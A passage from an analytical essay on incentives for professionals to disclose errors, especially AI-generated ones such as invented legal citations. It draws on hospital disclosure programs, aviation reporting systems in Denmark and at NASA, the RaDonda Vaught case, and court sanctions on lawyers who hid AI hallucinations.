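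The Illinois results may not transfer easily, even to other hospitals. The first tests of these programs were at academic medical centers that insured themselves and their doctors together. AHRQ points out that doctors in community hospitals often have different insurers from the hospital, and one party's admission can increase another's bill. The agency funded an extension of the Illinois program to ten Chicago-area hospitals to test whether it would work there. MedStar Health introduced a similar program in ten hospitals from 2014. In the *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, its vice president for quality and safety, David Mayer, still described such programs as the exception in American health care. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) write in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* that 25 years of effort have shown how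 difficult it is to make disclosure reliable.

### AI errors that a client cannot see

Some AI-caused errors are easy to discover, like the sponge. If a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, the other side can look it up and probably will. Other errors are harder to notice, like the overlooked symptom. A memo that misstates what a real source says looks normal to the person relying on it, and so does a clinical note from which an AI scribe has dropped a complaint of chest pain. If something goes wrong later, that person may blame bad luck.

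An apology law does little for the second kind. The associate doesn't want the client to learn about the error, and a rule about evidence doesn't prevent that. In the earlier example, the associate lost 5.5 by reporting and an average of 2 by staying silent. If an apology law as broad as British Columbia's reduced the sanction for a self-report from 3 to 2, the associate would still lose 4.5 by reporting, and so would still say nothing.

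The protection may help professionals even less when AI is involved, because the client often won't need the apology as evidence. Many AI tools keep a record of the prompt and the output. Once a client knows that an AI tool wrote part of the memo, their lawyer can ask for those records and compare them with the final version. The records might show that the output included a warning to check the source, or that the associate accepted the draft within a minute. Jurors in the experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues were much harsher on a radiologist who had overruled a correct warning from an AI system. An apology could therefore be very expensive if it leads a patient to ask for such a record, even if the law fully protects the apology itself.

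A compensation program protects the person who made the error more directly. If the firm tells the client, pays for the damage and treats the associate decently, the associate avoids most of the consequences of the client finding out. Hospitals can sometimes protect doctors similarly. Ho and Liu note that the federal database records malpractice payments by individual practitioners but not by institutions, so a hospital that pays on a doctor's behalf may keep the doctor's name out of the database. This makes it easier for the doctor to be honest but leaves the public record less complete.

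Professional firms may not see the savings that hospitals reported. According to *Comstock's*, a hospital's program begins after an unexpected medical outcome. The patient has usually noticed that something went wrong, even if they don't know why, and might sue to find out. An early explanation can prevent that lawsuit. A client who is satisfied with a faulty memo has no plans to sue, so disclosure can only add to the firm's costs in the short run. The Illinois program also told patients about errors that did no harm, but the research does not separate the effect of those conversations from the rest.

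The firm also has to consider its other clients. When a surgeon leaves a sponge in one patient, the hospital can compensate that patient and close the case. An AI tool's fault is likely to recur. If the firm has sent out 1,000 memos written with the same tool and tells one client that the tool invented a source, other clients who hear about it may ask the firm to check theirs. If 2% of the memos contain errors, checking them all would turn up about 20 more, each of which might lead to a claim. The firm would save a great deal of money by correcting the one memo and describing the problem as an isolated mistake by an associate.

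## Do just-culture programs and immunity raise reporting?

If a firm describes a faulty AI-assisted memo as one associate's isolated mistake, it will probably have to discipline the associate, and everyone else who uses the tool will notice. Advocates of a just culture want to prevent this with a policy that leaves honest error unpunished, corrects risky habits and punishes recklessness. Airlines and hospitals have adopted versions of it, and Denmark has gone further by giving pilots and air traffic controllers legal immunity when they report their own mistakes.

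### Which errors a just culture excuses

Kumah (2025), in *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, matches each kind of behavior with a response. When someone makes an honest error, such as misreading a label, the organization redesigns the system that made the error easy. When someone takes a risky shortcut, managers coach them. Discipline is for people who consciously disregard a substantial risk. The response depends on the behavior rather than the harm, so a nurse whose slip injured a patient gets the same treatment as one whose identical slip caused no harm.

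A guide from the aviation safety network GAIN, whose working group on the subject included airlines, unions and regulators, describes two tests that the psychologist James Reason recommended for judging an unsafe act. In the foresight test, managers ask whether the person knowingly did something that an average colleague would recognize as making a serious error more likely. In the substitution test, peers consider whether someone equally competent, motivated and qualified could have made the same error in similar circumstances. If so, the person is probably blameless. If not, managers look for gaps in training or experience before they consider negligence.

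Both tests are much older than generative AI, but they work fairly well for unchecked AI output.

| What the associate did | Likely category | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up every source, but mistook a real paper for an invented one with nearly the same title | Honest error | Require a link to each source |
| Checked a few sources and trusted the rest, as the whole team does | At-risk behavior | Coach the team and allow time for checking |
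| Checked nothing, knowing that the tool had invented sources in two other memos that week | Recklessness | Discipline |
| Told the partner that every source was genuine without having looked at any | Deliberate falsehood | Discipline, even if the sources turn out to be real |

The associate in the running example probably belongs in the second row. The foresight test counts against the associate, because the average professional now knows that AI tools invent sources. But if most colleagues would also have sent the memo, the associate passes the substitution test.

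AI drafts that a person approves are harder to classify. In the simulations that Ratwani described, three-quarters of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. A physician who reads such a draft carefully and still misses the error has done what most competent peers would do, while one who signs it unread has taken a shortcut. The signed message is the same either way, so the hospital would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as how long the draft was open.

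The substitution test can also excuse everybody when a bad habit is common. If nobody at the firm checks sources, every associate passes. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director at Denmark's aviation regulator, uses the term "practical drift" for everyday work gradually departing from the way a system was designed to run. A mostly reliable AI tool encourages this drift, because skipping a check usually has no consequences. GAIN's guide includes Patrick Hudson's refinement for such habits, in which managers coach people at all levels for condoning them. At the associate's firm, those people would include the partner who approved the memo.

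Employees also have to trust whoever decides which category applies. GAIN advises organizations to choose who will decide in advance, and suggests a team drawn from safety, operations, management and human resources. In one of GAIN's case studies, Alaska Airlines told staff that it would generally not discipline anyone who took part in an error investigation. It made an exception for a series of errors that showed a general lack of care, defined a series as "anything over one" and left the judgment to managers. Under that policy, the associate could report one invented source fairly safely but would have good reason to hide a second.

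New Zealand's aviation regulator had a policy of taking enforcement action only against recklessness, but the law it enforced also covered carelessness. The regulator believed this made many people hesitate to report safety failures to it. A law firm would have a similar problem, because its promise not to punish an associate does not bind a court or a professional regulator.

### Denmark and the Netherlands

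In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of reports that pilots and others had filed. According to Christensen, airlines and other operators criticized the regulator, and accident investigators stopped giving it additional information. In 1998, the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996.

The people who filed those reports had never had legal protection from prosecution. As far as the Danish accounts show, the rules on punishment did not change in 1997, so the fall is fairly good evidence that confidentiality matters in its own right. But this evidence compares only two years in one small country, with no similar country as a control.

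In 2000, the chairman of the Danish controllers' association went on prime-time television to explain what kept people from reporting. Parliament took up the matter and voted unanimously for a new law, which came into force in August 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) and SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describe its main features:

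- Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report safety problems, and can be fined if they don't.
- Officials who disclose a report commit an offense.
- Nobody can prosecute or discipline people on the basis of their own reports. To qualify, a person has to report within 72 hours, and the event must not involve an accident, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence.

The protection doesn't stop investigators from giving managers the name of a controller whose report suggests declining competence. The employer can then retrain the controller or move them to other duties. It can't do so as a punishment, though losing a license might still feel like one to the controller.

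In the first two years, pilots filed over 75% more reports than under the old system. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about 69% on flight operations and 24% on air traffic control. The increase lasted, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

Some of the increase may have been a recovery from the damage done in 1997. The 2003 paper does not specify the earlier period used for comparison. If pilots' reports had also halved and stayed at that level until the new law, a 75% increase would have brought them back to only about 88% of the 1996 figure.

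After the law, Danish air traffic controllers reported losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, about three times as often. They filed 15 such reports in the year before the law and 40 to 50 under it. GAIN reports that the total received by Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, rose from 15 to 980 in the year after the law. Most of the additional reports concerned events that controllers had not previously reported at all, such as equipment failures and small departures from procedure. The threefold increase is large, but it gives a firm no reason to expect a 65-fold increase in reports of invented sources.

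We cannot separate the effects of immunity, confidentiality and the duty to report, because all three began on the same day. Naviair also wrote to every controller, held briefings, introduced electronic reporting and set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists. Controllers heard back when the department received a report and again when it finished its analysis, and they met in groups twice a year to discuss recent cases. Clinicians often complain that nobody responds to their reports, so the feedback alone might have increased reporting considerably.

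The duty to report may have worked partly because aviation incidents tend to have two witnesses. If a controller makes a mistake, the pilot has to report it. The pilot's report does not incriminate the controller if the controller also reports the event. A controller who stays silent therefore gives up immunity and may well be found out. The law thus both reduced the sanction for self-reporting and made detection more likely. An AI-caused error often has only one witness. The associate's partner and client don't know about the invented source, so a firm that required reporting would have little means of enforcing the rule.

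The Dutch case concerns punishment rather than confidentiality. In 1998, the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet aborted takeoff in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers. The court found them "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them. Moxon reported in *Flight International* that controllers then filed half as many incident reports. The head of the Dutch air traffic service later said, "We are still suffering because of it."

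The controllers received no penalty, so the prosecution alone seems to have deterred their colleagues from reporting. Professional regulators who investigate AI errors could have the same effect even if they close most cases without a sanction. The figure comes from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, which was arguing for laws to protect controllers and so had reason to pick a striking example. But together with the Danish fall, it suggests that a single event can quickly destroy people's willingness to report.

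### Why American pilots report to NASA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes safety rules and can punish pilots who break them, so pilots have been wary of telling it about their mistakes. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an FAA program for reporting near collisions that ran from 1968 to 1971. The program initially offered immunity. The FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the agency abandoned the program.

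In December 1974, an airliner crashed in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The FAA launched a broader reporting program the following spring, but most aviation organizations opposed it. The FAA then asked NASA to receive and analyze the reports as an "honest broker". NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers already studied human error in aviation. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

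The FAA had already offered to waive discipline when it ran the program, so the tenfold increase in reports after NASA became involved suggests that it matters who receives them. But aviation organizations also began recommending the program to their members at that point. The tenfold figure comes from congressional testimony by people who wanted to keep the system and may have chosen a favorable comparison.

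The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It also removes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA says that NASA has never breached confidentiality. Analysts at NASA ASRS, the office that runs the system, may not also work for the FAA or an airline.

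NASA can ask reporters questions before it returns the identification strip. In the early years, about 16% of reports needed a follow-up call, and analysts reached around 70% of those reporters. An AI reporting system would need similar follow-up, since few people will think to include both the prompt and the model version.

Pilots get two kinds of protection. The FAA can't use the report itself to punish them. If it learns of the violation in another way, it also waives the fine or license suspension, provided that:

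- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. It leaves the names on these reports and sends copies to the FAA. Its reporting system therefore mostly collects near misses and minor violations.

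A pilot files the report as insurance, keeps the strip and shows it only if the FAA finds out about the violation. The FAA can still formally find that the pilot broke the rules, because it waives only the penalty. Under the five-year condition, a pilot with such a finding can't use the waiver again for some time. Filing a report does not count against the pilot, so a pilot can report any number of mistakes that nobody else notices.

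An anonymous report of this kind would carry little risk for the associate, because the partner would not learn who had sent it. It could also help other users more than an admission that went no further than the partner. But the client would still be relying on the memo. An associate who discovered the invented source the next morning would have plenty of time to meet the 10-day deadline, but a regulator could argue that one who never looked "should have been aware" of it on the day the memo went out.

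Originally, one report gave immunity to everyone involved in an incident, not just the person who filed it. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also claimed that the FAA already knew about most of the problems the reports identified.

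Supporters of the system replied that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement matters. NASA had found a matching report for only 175 of about 3,300 FAA inquiries from 1978. A congressman who oversaw the FAA added that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the agency missed its own 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether a report existed. The two sides compromised on the waiver that exists today, which covers only the person who files the report and lets the FAA complete its investigation. Eisenbraun wrote too soon afterward to judge whether the narrower protection reduced reporting.

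The airline's blank forms show that people can exploit immunity, but the forms also brought in reports. Someone who files to protect themselves still has to describe what happened. A firm might reasonably accept a few self-serving reports of AI errors to learn about other errors, as long as it did not protect people who had lied about checking.

### Pilots who trust the system and still don't report

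Under a European Union (2014) regulation, authorities collect safety reports to prevent accidents, not to establish who was at fault. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* surveyed 539 pilots based in Europe and compared their answers with those of Australian pilots in an earlier study. Australia had no equivalent legal definition of just culture.

| | European pilots | Australian pilots |
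|---|---|---|
| Trusted their airline's just culture | 84% | 57% |
| Had failed to report safety information, or had under-reported it | 33% | 53% |

The group with more trust was more open, as we would expect. But the study could not determine whether the law made the difference, and two groups of pilots can differ in other ways. If 84% of the European pilots trusted the system and 33% had under-reported, at least 17% had done both, though the figures do not show how often they under-reported.

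Christensen's explanation of why people report helps account for this group. A person has to recognize that something worth reporting has happened, know that the system exists, find it easy to use, expect some benefit and not be too afraid of the consequences. Immunity addresses only the last of these. Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 captains at European airlines for a student thesis and found that they generally liked the idea of a just culture. But it had not increased reporting as much as it could, and the thesis recommends that airlines help pilots understand the concept better.

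An associate who trusts the firm completely may still not report a source the AI tool made up if they caught it before sending the memo, because nothing went wrong. Better protection from punishment would not change that, but a button in the tool that sends the prompt and output to the firm's reviewers might.

### Hospitals and the RaDonda Vaught case

The evidence from hospitals is weaker. Kumah mentions hospitals where reporting increased significantly after they adopted just-culture principles but gives no figures. These hospitals often credited strong leadership, thorough training and consistent policies, so, as in Denmark, several things changed at once. Kumah also notes that critics doubt that such programs consistently lead to fair treatment, and that the field still needs standard ways to measure their effects. The University of Illinois study is more informative. Incident reports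 nearly doubled, but the program also included disclosure and compensation.

Surveys show that many hospital staff are not convinced that their hospital responds well to mistakes. The latest American results, in *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Tyler, Yalden and Fan, 2024), come from 445 hospitals. *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary from AONL, an association of nursing leaders, gives the number of respondents as 284,036. More than 80% said that staff worked together as an effective team, but only 64% gave positive answers about the response to error, which covers whether the hospital treats staff fairly after a mistake, learns from it and supports the people involved.

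That score does not seem to have improved recently. Slides that AHRQ, the agency behind the survey, prepared before the 2024 round also show 64% for response to error, compared with an average of 71% across all topics. Over a third of respondents still do not give a positive answer about how their hospital treats mistakes, more than two decades after patient safety became a national concern. Hospitals choose whether to submit their results, according to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*, and those with a harsh culture may be less likely to do so.

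RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, Tennessee, gave a patient the wrong medication, and the patient died. Vaught promptly reported the error, as the hospital required, according to *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024). The hospital fired her eight days later, and prosecutors charged her. In March 2022, a jury found her guilty of criminally negligent homicide and of abuse or neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation, according to *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* (Becker's Hospital Review).

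Vaught had overridden a safeguard on the medication-dispensing cabinet. Other nurses said they used such overrides every day, so a hospital that applied the substitution test might have treated the override as a common risky habit and looked at why nurses relied on it. Vaught had also given the wrong drug, and her peers might have disagreed about whether they could have made that mistake. The prosecutors did not have to apply the test.

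Many people expected the verdict to discourage reporting. The nursing researcher Linda Aiken predicted "a dampening effect" in KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict*. Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one academic hospital between May and July 2022, and all of them thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses report errors. Some said that managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed without their report. Several had become more cautious, and some refused to act on a doctor's spoken orders until the orders were in the computer, even if this delayed treatment.

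These interviews show that the nurses were afraid, but not that they reported fewer errors. Eight volunteers at one hospital can't represent a profession, and the researchers did not count reports before and after the verdict. Paradiso (2022) points out in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that the fear also predates the case. Reporting fell in the Netherlands, so a drop after the verdict would be unsurprising. Hospitals have the records to check, and comparing monthly reports in Tennessee and other states around March 2022 would give far better evidence than more interviews.

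Kentucky responded with a law in March 2024 that protects health workers from criminal liability for unintentional errors but does not prevent hospitals from firing them. The nurses whom Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed were disturbed by both Vaught's prosecution and her employer's treatment of her. Far more professionals lose their jobs over errors than go to court, so immunity from prosecution may leave most of the fear in place.

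### Do more reports lead to less harm?

GAIN's guide treats an increase in reports as a healthy sign. That is reasonable as a warning against punishing the units that report most, but people can file many reports without anyone becoming safer.

Some aviation reports have led directly to a repair. One moonless night, an air traffic controller near Las Vegas told a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet at the pilot's discretion. The pilot grew worried about the mountains and asked several times for the minimum safe altitude, which was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report from another pilot. It alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. Either pilot might have dismissed the event as one controller's lapse, and only someone who had both reports could see that the procedure was at fault. Reports of sources invented by AI tools need to be compared in the same way.

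Denmark has figures for a single hazard. Early reports there revealed many cases in which aircraft had entered a runway without permission or nearly done so, and the regulator ran a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002. Christensen gives the number of these runway incursions in private aviation:

| Year | Runway incursions |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

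The campaign probably caused some of the initial rise by making pilots more aware of the problem. The later fall could mean fewer incursions or that pilots had stopped reporting them. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year, so there is no sign that reporting in general collapsed, and a real improvement seems more likely. The reports had also shown that the problem mainly involved leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout, which gave the regulator something specific to fix. However, the figures aren't adjusted for the number of flights, and 9 is a small number.

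Hospitals have had less success. Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, conclude from earlier research that hospitals' incident reviews do not effectively reduce preventable harm. They also spoke to 110 people, mostly Australian health staff who worked on such reviews. Of those who completed a survey, 95% thought the reviews were valuable, but only 58% felt that organizations consistently accepted the recommendations. Reviewers described a "learned powerlessness" in which they expected hospitals to reject expensive changes to equipment or staffing, so they proposed cheaper and weaker ones.

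A firm could easily do the same with AI errors. After each report of an invented source, it could email all staff a reminder to check their citations but leave associates with the same tool and the same deadlines.

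## What have courts done to lawyers who hide AI errors?

An invented source would be much harder to hide in a court filing than in a client memo, where it may go unnoticed for years. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up every case a brief relies on, because a fake one discredits the argument built on it. The judge's staff may check too. If the judge finds a problem, the resulting order is usually public and often includes each false passage and the lawyer's explanation. Hospitals and consulting firms rarely publish anything similar, so court orders are the best public record of AI-caused errors and of what happens to the people who hide them.

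This record captures some errors better than others. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that a database lookup can expose a nonexistent case, or a citation that leads to a different case from the one named. Someone has to open the opinion to catch a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point. Elrod observed in *Fletcher* that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Courts may therefore be missing a growing share of the errors.

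### What the Charlotin database counts

Most counts of these cases come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It covers decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. According to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, the database contained 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. That total is consistent with the database's earlier growth, from 1,455 cases on May 17 to 1,522 around the end of that month.

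Many of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill AI found 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. In Britain, Lee (2026) classified 64% of the 100 confirmed or suspected cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms.

An entry does not always mean a punishment. Vaquill AI broke down the 587 American entries involving lawyers:

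| Feature of the entry | Entries | Share of 587 |
|---|---|---|
| Names the AI tool | 117 | 20% |
| Records a professional sanction | 116 | 20% |
| Records a payment of more than $1 | 158 | 27% |
| Records a payment of $5,000 or more | 69 | 12% |

The median payment was $3,000, and some payments include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Many of the remaining entries record a warning or an order to explain the error. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that about 28% of the incidents in the database had led to warnings and about 19% to fines.

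The first row of the table matters most to a developer, because four out of five entries don't name the AI tool. Courts can hold a lawyer responsible for a brief without finding out which tool generated the fake case.

Charlotin generally leaves out allegations that no court has confirmed and fake citations with no link to AI. The list also misses errors that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but chose not to write about. Charlotin told MPR News (2025) there were probably many more cases, because courts and parties often avoid a subject that is "very embarrassing for everyone involved". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) makes the same point about the two main American legal research services. In early June 2026, Lexis had put a warning on 889 decisions that discuss suspect citations and Westlaw on 797, while Charlotin had listed 1,058 American cases. All three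 can include only errors that a court noticed and wrote about.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases decided by October 2025 and found that 90% of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Lawyers in small practices may have less help checking their filings. Large firms may also be better at catching errors before a judge does, or at settling the matter quietly with the other side.

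### Four cases, from error to sanction

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Lawyers suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT for research and cited cases that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's summary of the ruling, the judge penalized them for failing to correct the record promptly as well as for the original mistake.

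In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit judges found the errors themselves. They sent the lawyer a list of 16 invented quotations and 5 other serious misstatements, and asked how she had checked her brief. After she blamed public copies of the cases, the judges searched the free databases she named and could not find the quotations in any of them. Two of the other sources she named were AI products. She admitted using AI only when the court asked directly, and even then said it had just helped organize her arguments and shorten her paragraphs. The court did not believe her and fined her $2,500 in February 2026. Judge Elrod wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

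This lawyer hid the cause of the errors, but the judges accepted that she had not known about the errors themselves until they pointed them out. Unlike the associate, she never knew about an error that nobody else had seen.

In the Ninth Circuit case *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), two lawyers filed an immigration brief with nonexistent cases and misattributed quotations. Their motion to correct the brief gave them a chance to be honest, but according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*, they blamed typographical mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible. They eventually conceded that their brief writers had probably used AI without permission. In June 2026, the court fined each lawyer $2,500, suspended both from practicing before it for six months and ordered them to disclose any use of AI in their filings for two years.

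The fine for each lawyer was the same as in *Fletcher*, but the suspension was a much heavier penalty. The judges said the sanctions were severe because the lawyers had repeatedly failed to be candid. Lesser sanctions might have been appropriate, they added, if the lawyers had used their motion to correct to disclose the use of AI and apologize for failing to check. The judges wrote that lawyers who discover any error in a filing should immediately alert both the court and opposing counsel and disclose where the error came from. Under that standard, the associate's "updated version" of the memo would not be enough, even if every source in it were now real.

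*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, was far more expensive. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles*, three of the plaintiffs' briefs together contained 15 invented cases and 8 invented quotations. The ABA Journal reports that after the defendants' lawyers flagged the errors, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer removed the false material and refiled the argument, which the judge called an attempted cover-up. The new version still misstated the law.

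The judge struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, partly because one of the clients appeared to have helped produce the fake citations. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) puts the lawyers' total cost at $110,204.38, made up of a $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 of the defendants' legal fees. *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that a local lawyer had to pay 15% of the fees for not participating meaningfully in the case.

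### Blaming a draft

Lawyers often admit that a filing is wrong but offer an explanation that leaves out AI. A Nebraska lawyer denied using AI and told the state's supreme court that he had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that later malfunctioned, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). The justices were not convinced and referred him for discipline.

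In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina describes a lawyer in a federal prosecutor's office, with 30 years' experience, who accidentally saved another document over a draft brief. He "panicked", used AI to catch up and did not check the result. When the plaintiff pointed out false quotations, the lawyer called them a clerical error caused by filing an unfinished draft. He repeated much of this explanation under oath, and mentioned AI only when the judge went through the false passages one at a time.

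The lawyer's supervisors had already found his explanation "unusual", but the head of the office said he first heard about the AI in the courtroom, after the office had spent weeks dealing with the error. News reports cited in the ruling said the Justice Department fired the lawyer the next day. The judge thought the lawyer's conduct would normally justify serious sanctions, but imposed only a public reprimand because the lawyer had already suffered professional consequences. Fines alone can therefore greatly understate *S*, the total loss from being caught.

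A rushed explanation can cause trouble even if nobody is lying. In one case, the Oregon Supreme Court asked the plaintiffs about nonexistent citations produced with a tool called LegalAI. They replied in less than 12 hours with a declaration that cited at least four more nonexistent cases, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026). The court dismissed their petition. Lawyers should probably warn the court immediately, then submit the corrected filing once someone has checked it.

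### Oregon's price list

The $15,500 fine in *Couvrette* came from a formula that the Oregon Court of Appeals had recently developed in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio*. It works out to $500 for each of the 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of the 8 invented quotations. The table applies these rates to other cases, although the courts in those cases did not use them. Charlotin lists the Alabama case.

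| Case | False material | Fine at Oregon's rates | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette* | 15 cases, 8 quotations | $15,500 | Fined the lawyer $15,500, awarded fees and dismissed the claims |
| *Fletcher* | 16 quotations, plus 5 misstatements | $16,000 for the quotations | Fined the lawyer $2,500 |
| *Miller v. Regions Bank* (Alabama) | 4 quotations | $4,000 | Disqualified the lawyer for six months and referred them to the bar |
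| *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* (Oregon) | 2 cases | $1,000 | Accepted the firm's own remedies |

Without a formula, a lawyer deciding whether to confess can't easily predict the penalty. On the same day as the Alabama ruling, a federal court in California decided not to sanction a lawyer who had cited three invented cases, though the courts may have had good reasons for treating these lawyers so differently. A lawyer who knows that the penalty for admitting to one invented case is $500 may be less frightened than one who imagines a suspension.

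The formula is a weak incentive to confess because it bases the penalty on the number of falsehoods. A lawyer who reports an invented case owes the same $500 as one who waits for the other side to find it, so staying silent is cheaper on average if there is any chance that nobody will notice. A lawyer who has found one invented case also has a reason not to look for a second, because each one adds to the penalty.

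In practice, Oregon's courts use some discretion when setting sanctions. Hoodline's *Salem Lawyer Slammed With $10K After AI Cooks Up Fake Cases* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeals imposed a $10,000 sanction for a brief with false quotations and 15 fabricated citations. At $500 per citation and $1,000 per quotation, the total could not be exactly $10,000, so the judges seem to have adjusted it. In *Williams v. Honl*, Lagesen (2026) ordered the lawyers to pay $8,044.25 of their opponent's fees but gave them 28 days to file a new brief.

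Judges can therefore reward candor, but the formula doesn't guarantee a discount. Most of the incentive to be honest comes from the other consequences. In *Couvrette*, legal fees made up 86% of the monetary sanctions, and some of those fees paid for the dispute over sanctions. A prompt and complete admission would have avoided much of that dispute, and might have saved the lawyers more than halving the fine would have.

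### Does candor pay?

Many judges say that hiding an AI error leads to harsher sanctions, and a review of recent cases broadly supports this. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) took 100 of the most recent resolved American cases involving lawyers from Charlotin's database, then kept those with a meaningful link to AI, a final outcome and enough information about how the lawyer had responded. The seriousness of the original error mattered a great deal, and nearly every highly material error led to a serious consequence. But serious consequences were also substantially more common when lawyers misled the court, blamed others, repeated the misconduct or introduced new errors after being warned, and markedly less common when lawyers promptly admitted what had happened.

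Individual cases fit this pattern. Edwards (2026), in *Kattom v. Bondi*, describes a lawyer who used ChatGPT to draft an urgent motion to stop a deportation he thought was imminent. After the court listed his invented cases and incorrect quotations, he took responsibility, admitted he had not fully checked them and suggested a $1,000 fine. The judge praised his honesty and fined him that amount, to be paid out of his own pocket. In a Delaware case, three lawyers broke the rules, but the judge spared the one who had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for it. The other two faced $3,000 sanctions, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

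The candid lawyer in *Kattom* still paid $1,000, while the evasive one in *Fletcher* paid $2,500. The $1,500 difference is small compared with the embarrassment of a published order, which both suffered. The larger benefit of candor is probably avoiding suspension, dismissal and the loss of a job.

Feldman's result may also have other explanations. Lawyers who admit errors promptly may have made fewer of them, or may have cleaner records or better advisers. Those who lied in the brief may be more likely to lie about it afterward. Judges who say that honesty would have earned a lighter sanction are also partly addressing other lawyers, and nobody can check whether they would have imposed one.

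Even if candor caused all of the difference, the comparison would cover only people a court had already caught. It would show that a lawyer under questioning should tell the truth, but not whether the associate should speak up before anyone asks.

To see how the court record could mislead, suppose that 1,000 lawyers each discover an invented case in a brief they have filed.

| What the lawyers do | Number of lawyers | Loss for each |
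|---|---|---|
| Tell the court before anyone notices | 100 | $1,500 |
| Stay silent and are never caught | 810 | $0 |
| Stay silent, but admit the error when caught | 45 | $2,000 |
| Stay silent, then make excuses when caught | 45 | $20,000 |

A researcher who reads published orders mainly sees the last two rows, where admitting the error reduces the loss by 90%. But the 900 lawyers who stayed silent lost an average of $1,100, less than the $1,500 that the most honest lawyers lost. A lawyer who planned to confess only if caught could expect to lose even less.

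In this example, staying silent is worse for the lawyer than confessing once the chance of being caught rises above about 14%. The real chance may well be higher for an invented case in a contested lawsuit, so lawyers may have good selfish reasons to confess. The chance could easily be lower for subtler errors or for the associate's memo.

### Lawyers who found the error first

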